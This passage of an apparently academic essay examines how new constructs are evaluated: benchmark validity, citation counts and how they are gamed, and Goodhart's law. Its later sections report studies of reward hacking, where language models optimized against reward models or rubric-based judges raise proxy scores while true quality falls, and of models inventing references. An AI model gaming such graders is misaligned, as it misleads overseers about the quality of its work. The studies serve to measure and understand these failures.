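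Language models can help find such cases. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, used a model to convert 4,452 personality questions from 459 scales into lists of numbers that are similar when the questions have similar meanings. Scales with similar names but dissimilar questions are candidates for the jingle fallacy, and scales with dissimilar names but similar questions are candidates for the jangle fallacy. The number of candidates depends on a threshold for "similar", which Wulff and Mata admit is arbitrary. Fixing one fallacy can also cause the other, because merging labels can put dissimilar scales under one name and splitting labels can give similar scales different names.

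The same model used only the wording of scales' questions to predict how strongly the scales correlate in real data. For questions outside its training data, predicted and actual strengths correlated at 0.63. The model is therefore useful as an early check on a new questionnaire, but its accuracy also suggests that some correlations between questionnaires add little information beyond the wording of the questions. *What are we really measuring?* (2026) argues that shared vocabulary can produce such correlations without any shared psychology. Similar questions may also correlate because they are about the same behaviour, but a new construct has stronger support if it predicts something other than answers to similar questions.

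Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends comparing how two measures correlate with other variables when they are suspected of measuring the same thing. Researchers state in advance which outcomes should correlate equally with both measures and which should correlate more with one, then test those predictions. If grit and conscientiousness relate to everything else in the same way, giving grit a separate name adds nothing.

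### Concepts used to test AI systems

Similar problems arise with *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule that AI developers use to compare models. For example, a benchmark of school mathematics problems may be described as measuring "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which is a construct that the score measures indirectly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, mostly from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. A little over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages are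 approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

Many developers also let convenience determine what they measured. In 12.3% of cases they took their tasks entirely from data that was already available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how well it performs with larger numbers.

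A paper can define a concept carefully and still measure something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models in a similar order. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they compared the rankings on the remaining 48.

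Rankings on two benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as "bias" or "refusal", often had a correlation near or below zero. This looks like the jingle fallacy, although safety concepts may simply have several parts. Ability benchmarks had the opposite problem: a "reasoning" benchmark often agreed with a "knowledge" benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark.

Because reasoning and knowledge are correlated, a new ability concept can appear to predict many results when it is only tracking general ability. The correlation doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Among schoolchildren of mixed ages, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Similarly, some models may be better at almost everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of concepts doesn't correct for this.

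How a benchmark is scored also matters. When Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks into three formats, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When they instead used only two groups, benchmarks scored by a language-model judge and all the others, sharing a concept no longer helped predict similar rankings.

BBQ, a popular benchmark, is meant to measure social bias. A typical question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agrees more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report no other bias benchmark for recent commercial models, so improving a model's reasoning could make it seem less biased.

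"Over-refusal" is a more successful new concept. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Developers introduced over-refusal to catch models that also decline harmless requests. Models that do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do badly on the other, so the concept exposes a failure that the old score rewarded. It is less clear that over-refusal is a separate trait, since a single tendency to refuse would produce the same pattern. In Desai and colleagues' analysis of individual answers, a model with two traits predicted the results better than a model with one, but their one-trait model can't represent an inverse relation between the two kinds of benchmark unless one of the scores is reversed first.

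### Scores for a new construct and cheap ways to raise them

The most useful score for a new construct is probably how much it improves predictions on data someone else chose in advance. One predicts an outcome from the existing measures, adds the new measure, and records the increase in the share of variation explained. This can take years in psychology but can be quick for AI. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results at fairly low cost.

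Renaming a known construct can raise this score. Suppose a trait explains 36% of the variation in an outcome, but half of the variation in an existing questionnaire's scores is random noise. The questionnaire then explains only 18% of the variation in the outcome. If someone writes an equally noisy questionnaire about the same trait and gives it a new name, the two together explain 24%, because combining them cancels some of the noise. The score rises by six percentage points even though the "new construct" adds no knowledge. Doubling the length of the old questionnaire with equally good questions would have added the same six points, so it is fairer to compare the two questionnaires together with a lengthened version of the old one.

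Elson and colleagues want journals to require evidence from a separate sample that a new measure is not redundant or that it improves prediction. They recommend statistical models that separate the trait from the noise, which would expose this trick. The choice of outcome also matters, because a questionnaire about worrying will predict answers to another questionnaire about worrying.

Agreement between laboratories is another possible score, and existing measures often do poorly on it. Goos, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting*, examined measures from the Many Labs projects, in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology studies. They could calculate Cronbach's alpha, a common index of how consistently people answer a measure's questions, for 19 measures in an average of 35 laboratories. Alpha varied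 significantly between laboratories for 14 of these measures. They also tested whether each measure's questions captured a single thing, and no measure passed consistently across laboratories.

Researchers can raise alpha without measuring anything better, for example by asking nearly the same question several times. They also often drop questions that lower it, but the gain may not hold in other samples. Goos and colleagues cite earlier work that found suspiciously many published alphas at 0.70, the usual threshold for acceptability, and few just below it. One would expect this pattern if researchers were adjusting or selectively reporting their results to reach the threshold.

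Laboratories can easily agree on their measurements if a concept is defined as something trivial to measure. If "creativity" in a story means the number of different words it contains, every laboratory will give the same story the same score. Laboratories should therefore have to agree on how the concept relates to other things, such as whether the word count predicts which stories readers find original.

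Training on a benchmark can break those relations. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem with coaching pupils for intelligence tests. If coaching also improves their schoolwork, the test may still be measuring intellectual ability, but if it improves only their test scores, the test is a poor measure of that ability. Similarly, a developer can check whether a model that improved on a reasoning benchmark also improved on unfamiliar problems.

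Fixing the data in advance gives less protection against chance results when an AI system proposes many constructs. If it tests 1,000 useless constructs against the same data and accepts any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, about 50 will pass. Testing those 50 on new data with the same threshold would leave two or three.

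## Adoption and citations as evidence

Testing a concept on new data takes time, so people who have to judge one often look at whether other researchers have cited or adopted it. But 500 citations to the paper that introduced a definition don't show that the definition is a success, because researchers can cite the paper without using the definition, and those who use it may make no more progress than they would have with the old one.

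Suppose a psychologist publishes a new definition of burnout. One author cites the paper in a string of eight references to show that burnout is a popular topic. Another uses the definition because a reviewer insisted on it. A third finds that, unlike the older definitions, it predicts which nurses will resign. Each adds one to the paper's citation count, but unless adoption is itself part of fruitfulness, only the third gives us much reason to think the definition is fruitful.

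### Why authors cite

In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed researchers who had published a paper in 2015 and asked each of them how much two of its references had influenced the research. The 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the paper would have been very similar without the reference, 2 meant the reference affected only a small part of the paper, such as a sentence or two in the discussion, and 5 meant it motivated the whole project. They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2.

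Ratings of 4 and 5 are the closest evidence that an author adopted a definition, because 4 covers the choice of a theory or method. The estimated chance of such a rating was 6.2% for a reference with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. So even for a paper with 10,000 citations, about four in five come from authors whose main choices it did not shape. The true share of citations that merit a 4 or 5 may be lower, since few people like to admit that a work they cited made no difference to them.

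Researchers sometimes cite a paper for reasons that have little to do with its content. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), about 200 researchers gave their reasons for citing one paper rather than another. Of these, 46% said the author's popularity mattered, 32% wanted to please a journal they hoped to publish in, and 11% copied references from another paper's list. The survey also found that 23% cited papers to criticize them.

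It is hard to tell meaningful citations from perfunctory ones by reading the text around them, though doing so would help. *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017) describes citations as *perfunctory* when the author adds no comment or the cited work is not firmly relevant. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) reports a study by Willett in which independent readers agreed with authors only to a limited extent about the authors' reasons for citing. A program that classifies citations from the text would have the same difficulty.

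Citations also attract more citations. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) distinguishes substantive citations, which acknowledge an influence, from rhetorical ones, which help to persuade the reader. A paper probably becomes more useful for persuasion as its citation count rises. In a related survey experiment, Teplitskiy and colleagues asked respondents to rate papers they had cited, and showed only some of them the citation count first. For papers in the less-cited half of their field, respondents who saw the count gave lower ratings for overall quality, significance and novelty.

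### Use without a citation

Citation counts also miss a lot of use. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) used a statistical model of text to find phrases that unmistakably refer to one discovery, such as "quantum discord", and matched them to the papers that founded each topic. A *hidden citation* occurs when an author uses such a phrase without citing any of the founding papers. Across 343 topics in physics, Meng and colleagues found on average about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for every ordinary one, though they warn that figures for single papers are provisional.

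The more often authors mention a topic, the less likely they are to cite its founding papers (a correlation of −0.61), so citation counts understate the use of the most widely discussed concepts more than that of others. The chance of a citation also drops by about 20% over twenty years. When authors don't cite the founding paper, about 60% of the time they cite another work that does, such as a review or a textbook.

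Counting phrases is therefore a better measure of a definition's use, but the count can't always start early. For 78.8% of the founding papers, the phrase does not appear in the title or abstract, which suggests that other people usually coined it later. One phrase can also cover several definitions, as with the 15 tests called "job satisfaction scale".

Counts of adoptions or citations can't show that a definition helped. A count of papers that mention the BBQ benchmark, for example, would make its uptake look successful despite doubts about whether BBQ measures bias.

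### How long recognition takes

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a model of how a paper gathers citations. It has three ingredients: papers with many citations attract more, interest in any paper fades with age, and papers differ in *fitness*, which stands for everything that makes researchers respond to one paper more than another. Together these give the total number of citations after time *t*:

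*c*(*t*) = *m*(exp[*λ* Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*)] − 1).

Here *λ* is the paper's relative fitness, *μ* sets how long it takes to gather most of its citations, and *σ* sets how spread out they are. Wang and colleagues set *m*, the average number of references in a new paper, to 30. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 over time, so the paper's lifetime citation total is *m*(exp *λ* − 1). This total depends on fitness but not on speed.

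Suppose two papers both have *λ* = 1 and *σ* = 1, but one has a characteristic time of three years and the other of twelve. In the model, both eventually receive about 52 citations, but three years after publication the first has 19 and the second has 3. Anyone who ranked them by citations at that point would think the first far better.

A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in a given year to its papers from the previous two years. For the journal *Cell*, it fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 a decade later. Yet Wang and colleagues estimate that a typical *Cell* paper's lifetime citations rose from 366 to 573 between 1996 and 2005, while the time it took to gather most of them grew from 2.4 years to 4. The impact factor fell even as the papers became more influential, because their influence came later.

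Wang and colleagues also tested whether early citations can predict later ones. They fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s, and predicted a range for each paper's total at thirty years. The true total fell within the range for 93.5% of the papers. This is a good result, but predicting a range is much easier than predicting a ranking, and most papers are easy cases because they never get many citations. Early and late counts don't correlate for the papers that end up with the most citations, which are the ones people most want to identify. The model also can't predict a revival caused by outside events. For example, citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random graphs rose sharply four decades after publication, when other scientists began to study networks.

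Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how common such delays are. A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that receives few citations for years and then suddenly many. Their measure starts from a straight line between the paper's citations in its first year and those in its best year. For each year *t* up to the best one, *tₘ*, one takes the shortfall of the actual citations *cₜ* below the line *ℓₜ*, and divides it by *cₜ*, or by 1 if there were none:

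*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*)/max(1, *cₜ*).

If a paper's yearly citations grow steadily from 0 to 10 over ten years, *B* is 0. If it has no citations until it gets 10 in the tenth year, *B* is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22 million papers with at least one citation, and a score of 45 would be in the top 1%. They found a continuous range of delays, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers.

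Two of the fifteen most extreme cases introduced standard ideas in statistics. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis began rising sharply in 2002, and citations of Edwin Wilson's 1927 paper on a confidence interval for proportions began rising in 1999. But a late citation doesn't always mean late use. Statisticians had used principal component analysis for decades before 2002, often without citing Pearson.

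For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties (papers that drew little attention for years before being widely cited), at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields. This is a problem for any measure of uptake that counts only the researchers a concept was meant for. A survey of Pearson's intended readers would have missed most of the people who later cited his paper.

An early citation score favours definitions that people in the author's own field can use immediately. It often can't rank the rest, because they have no citations yet. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, found that 72.1% of papers from 2009 had no citations after five years. That figure includes news items and letters, but even among papers with at least five references, 25.6% had no citations.

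### When careers depend on the count

Universities and funders have used citations to judge researchers for decades, so there is plenty of evidence of what happens when citation counts become a target. Fire and Guestrin looked for signs of Goodhart's law in a database of more than 120 million papers. The share of papers that cite earlier work by one of their own authors rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014. The highest number of self-citations in a single paper rose from 10 to more than 250. Reference lists grew longer even though the average paper shrank from 14.4 pages to 8.4.

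In a sample of 3.29 million papers, those with longer reference lists tended to have more citations after five years (a correlation of 0.48). This may be because papers in fields where everyone cites a lot both give and receive more citations, so an author wouldn't necessarily get more citations by adding references.

These trends fit Goodhart's law but are weak evidence for it. Researchers now write more papers, so they have more of their own work to cite, and online search makes it easier to find other people's. Fire and Guestrin also had no separate measure of a paper's value, so they could show that behaviour changed but not how much worse citations had become as a measure of value.

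Italy provides a better test because its rules changed at a known time. A 2010 law required anyone seeking a university post to obtain a national qualification. In the sciences, candidates normally had to beat thresholds on two of three indicators: number of articles, number of citations, and *h*-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's papers each have at least *h* citations). Self-citations counted toward the citation total and the *h*-index.

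*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) compares Italy with ten other rich countries by the share of each country's citations that come from papers with an author in the same country. This share includes citations between colleagues who agree to cite one another, which a count of self-citations would miss. Italy's share rose by 1.8 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, much like the others. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 points, compared with an average of about 3.6 for the other ten.

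International collaboration also raises this share, because a paper by Italian and French authors counts as domestic for both countries. Baccini and colleagues considered alternative explanations and concluded that the pattern strongly suggests strategic citing. Earlier work they cite, covering four research areas, found that self-citation increased among scientists who still needed to meet the thresholds. *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019), a reply, disputes the rise and credits the evaluations with increasing the impact of Italian research. Given the timing and the comparison with other countries, gaming probably explains at least part of the change, but we can't identify which citations were strategic from country totals.

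People can also buy citations. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated suspicious authors among 1.6 million profiles on Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, and found a company that sold citations. They invented a researcher and paid the company for 50 citations, which arrived in five papers. Two of those papers mentioned none of their listed references in the text. The average physics paper in Meng and colleagues' collection has 1.4 citations, so a purchase this small could make an ordinary definition look successful.

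Before contacting the company, Ibrahim and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 20 papers under the invented name and posted them on preprint servers. The papers cited only one another and nonexistent papers. Google Scholar listed the fictional author with 380 citations and an *h*-index of 19, which ranked 36th by citations among researchers on the site in the field of "Fake News".

### What language models have changed

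Language models sometimes invent references, which can also distort citation data even when nobody intends to cheat. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references have no match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used the rate of unmatched references from before language models were common as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three large collections, and 1.9% in a fourth, which covers mainly social science and law. They estimate about 147,000 invented references in these collections in 2025. When they traced biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

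Other studies have found the same increase in single fields. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked suspicious references in computing education by hand and confirmed 3 invented ones at the SIGCSE conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

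An invented reference doesn't add to any real paper's citation count, so at these rates the direct damage is small. The real references suggested by models matter more. Zhao and colleagues found that papers containing invented references tend to cite more prominent authors in their real references than similar papers do.

Direct tests show that language models strongly favor famous work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined the references that ten models produced in four fields. The genuine references had a median of between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with field medians of between 50 and 100. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues that had a similar result.

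In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed more than 63,000 citation passages from language-processing papers and had six models write replacements. The models chose older and more popular papers than the human authors had, and criticized the cited work less often. One advantage was that they more often cited people outside the author's circle of collaborators.

But these tests don't show how researchers cite when they use models. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that researchers who adopted language models became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and also cited younger and slightly less-cited work. This likely differs from the test results because researchers use models to search for papers and then choose among the results, while a model writing alone relies more on what it learned in training. *LLM assisted writing deserves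 empirical evaluation* (2026) finds that papers written with a model's help have longer and more varied reference lists, but warns that these may include more references with little relevance.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends from before 2023 continued. The average number of references was already growing. That growth has recently levelled off in computer science and physics but sped up in the health and life sciences. Longer reference lists inflate any score based on raw citation counts. If the average list grows from 30 references to 45, each paper makes 50% more citations, even if no definition has become more fruitful.

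### Many judges or a few

There is still a good case for using citations as evidence. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on citations, calls the citation count a community verdict. One researcher may cite a definition out of vanity or habit, but researchers' bad reasons differ, so they should partly cancel out over thousands of decisions.

The survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues supports this to some extent. If their estimates hold for all of a paper's citations, a paper with 10,000 citations has about 2,060 that mark a major influence, and a paper with 1,000 has about 156. The first paper then has ten times as many citations but about thirteen times as many that mark a major influence, so raw counts rank the papers correctly but understate the gap.

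Faking citations across a whole field is also hard. Even after the change in Italy, 69% of the country's citations came from papers with no Italian author. Purchased citations are often missing from more selective databases. Ibrahim and colleagues compared five suspicious authors with similar authors who were not suspicious, and looked up their peak-year citations in Scopus, which accepts only journals that a board has reviewed. Scopus lacked 96% of the suspicious authors' citations and 43% of the others'.

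Tong and colleagues compare papers only with others from the same field and year. This removes two more known biases, since older papers have had more time to collect citations and biologists cite more than mathematicians do. Matching doesn't remove other biases, including those from the author's fame and the speed of recognition. For example, the two papers with 19 and 3 citations could come from the same field and year.

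The first part of this defence depends on independence. If *n* people's errors of judgement have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people, assuming that they are all equally accurate. For 1,000 authors with *r* = 0, this is 1,000. With *r* = 0.1 it is about 10. Human authors have never been fully independent, because they read one another's reference lists and notice which papers are already popular. But if many of them ask the same few models what to cite, *r* could rise a great deal.

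In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far models prefer to cite the same papers. They took 120 papers on one topic in machine learning, repeatedly showed a model 30 of them at random, and asked it to write a short piece citing at most 10. They kept the real titles and abstracts but used false author names, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts.

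All eleven models, from three companies, cited some papers disproportionately often. Each model's twelve most-cited papers received between 23% and 30% of its citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. The models also largely favoured the same papers. A single pattern accounted for about 70% of the variation in their preferences, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration, so using models from different companies would add only limited variety.

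Eight human experts did part of the same task and showed no detectable shared preference. Their comparison with the models is limited because one person completed 41 of the experts' 53 lists, and careless choices would have produced the same result. The models' agreement may reflect a shared error, but it may also reflect the quality of the papers or training data that showed which ones people cite. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no independent measure of quality.

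Shared preferences would make citations easier to game, whichever explanation is right. Alemohammad and colleagues could predict the models' choices from the text of the papers alone. Someone who wanted citations for a new definition could therefore rewrite the paper's abstract until one model reliably chose it, and the other models would probably choose it too. Before models made these choices, the same person would have had to persuade thousands of researchers with different interests.

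A more robust count would include only papers that use the definition in a result. When authors relied on the same model to choose the definition, it would also treat their papers as closer to one judgement than to many. Nobody can make this second correction at present, because databases don't record which model an author consulted.

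## Theory and experiments on optimizing a proxy

A definition can top a citation ranking because someone bought the citations, or because its paper came out as the subject became fashionable. An audit might expose bought citations but would not correct for lucky timing. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which selecting by a proxy can weaken the proxy's connection with the goal, and all four can affect a score for definitions.

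### Noise, extremes, causes and gaming

Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 candidate definitions of burnout and adopts the one that best predicts which of 200 nurses will resign. That definition is probably better than most of the others, but it probably also fit those 200 nurses partly by chance, so it will usually predict less well for the next 200. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* failure. It can happen even if nobody cheats or makes a mistake, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it affects every inexact measure.

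A pattern that holds among ordinary cases can also break down at the extremes, a problem called *extremal* failure. Usage counts in Mathlib, for example, are some guide to which definitions contributors consider important, but the most used item is part of the machinery for reading numerals.

In *causal* failure, someone acts on the measure, or on something that links it to the goal, and the action breaks the link. For example, textbook authors usually include a definition because scientists already find it useful. After the 2006 vote on planets, they could include the new definition because it was official. The number of textbooks that included it therefore became a worse guide to its usefulness, even if nobody meant to mislead.

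*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own goals. If a university pays researchers for every citation of their definitions, whoever introduced "evenish" can buy 50 citations and claim the money. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. People can also exploit a measure without falsifying anything. If a prize committee honours the most cited definition on a shortlist, whoever draws up the shortlist can help their own theory by leaving off its well-cited rivals. Computer programs can exploit a score too, as Douglas Lenat found with EURISKO, an early program that invented concepts.

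### Choosing the best of 1,000

The effect of noise is easy to calculate if the true value and the error are both normally distributed. Let *V* be a definition's true value, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let the proxy be *P* = *V* + *X*, where the error *X* is independent of *V* and has mean 0 and variance 3. The proxy's variance is 1 + 3 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2 and its correlation with *V* is 0.5.

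The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning definition therefore has an expected proxy score of 3.24 × 2, or about 6.5. Its expected true value is much lower, because only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from true value:

expected *V* = *P* × Var(*V*)/(Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)) ≈ 6.5 × 1/4 ≈ 1.6.

The other 4.9 points are luck. A true value of 1.6 is still good, but about 50 of the 1,000 candidates are probably at least that good. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

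| Candidates | Winner's expected proxy score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

In this model, adding more candidates always helps, though by less and less. This kind of noise makes the winner look better than it is, but it never causes over-optimization.

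*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about AI agents, suggests that regressional failure is the easiest to correct, because one can "just use Bayes". Here that means dividing every score by four. This corrects the estimate of the winner's value, but the same definition still wins. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a definition that scores 6 with an error variance of 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. One that scores 4 in a larger study, with an error variance of 1, has an expected true value of 2 and is the better choice.

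Making this correction requires an estimate of how large the errors are. That estimate requires a set of definitions whose true value is already clear, and for fruitfulness, such a set may take decades to collect.

### When one error can be enormous

The calculation also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, which may not be true of citation counts. A paper that introduces a definition might also describe useful software, and collect 50,000 citations from people who never read the definition.

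Suppose ten of the 1,000 candidates benefit from accidents like this, each worth between 50 and 5,000 points on the scale above. The definition with the biggest accident will then win. Since the accidents have nothing to do with quality, its expected true value is about 0, the same as that of a definition picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of its exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that for every *t* > 0,

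*e*^(*tx*) Pr(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* grows.

A very high score usually results from both a high true value and a high error when errors are normally distributed, but from one enormous error when they are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected candidates eventually falls back to the average of all candidates as the score required for selection rises. If the error has a light enough tail, the expected true value instead grows without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound.

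The comparison between the two tails matters for definitions because a few concepts, such as temperature, may be thousands of times more fruitful than a typical one. If so, an extreme citation count could reflect real fruitfulness, and the proof would not apply. Nobody has measured fruitfulness well enough to settle this.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal also determines how badly optimization fails. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In the example with ten accidents, selection is useless, but it would do harm if the accidents mostly happened to bad definitions.

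### An experiment with a stand-in for the truth

Over-optimization is hard to study because researchers must keep measuring the true goal as the proxy rises, and human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead measured the true goal with the scores of a large *reward model*, a model whose scores are used to train another model. Several later studies have copied this design.

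This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Gao and colleagues used it to compare pairs of answers to written instructions, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

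They optimized in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling has the language model write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the example with 1,000 definitions. *Reinforcement learning* repeatedly adjusts the language model to make answers with high proxy scores more likely. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score *R*, counted from a starting value of 0:

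best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and *β* sets how strongly further optimization reduces the improvement. Their values differ between the two methods. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. For example, if *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the peak would come at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1).

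Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because under such noise the expected true value rises whenever the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in a proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so they could be optimized further before the true value fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

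These results measure how far the proxy model's scores diverge from the gold model's, which may themselves diverge from what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and warned that the formulas might fail for stronger ones. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

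More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The formula also implies that the amount of optimization worth doing grows only with the logarithm of the data. This is bad news for anyone who wants to train a proxy for fruitfulness on the history of science, since there are few pairs of definitions for which historians could confidently say which was the more fruitful.

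### Training against judges and rubrics

Developers now often train models on grades from a language-model judge using a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. A developer who wanted a model to propose better definitions could easily do the same, because a judge can grade thousands of proposals in the time a mathematician needs to read one.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions in this way, using a cheap judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on separate questions, and both the cheap judge and a stronger one marked the answers. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, which is too expensive for marking every training answer. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score reached 31.2%. That score then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the cheap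 judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues note that a judge with a constant bias could not produce this pattern, because the bias would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

A rubric score can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two causes. To measure the judge's mistakes, they took the criteria it had newly begun to credit and had three stronger models check whether the answers deserved the credit. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to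 give full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

The strong judge did not solve the other problem, that answers can score better on a rubric and still be worse overall. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave a panel of model judges the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out.

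A rubric for definitions could easily have the same fault. It is much harder to list all the ways a definition can be pointless than to list what a good proposal contains, such as examples, connections to known theorems and some open questions. A proposal for a pointless definition like "evenish" could include all of these features.

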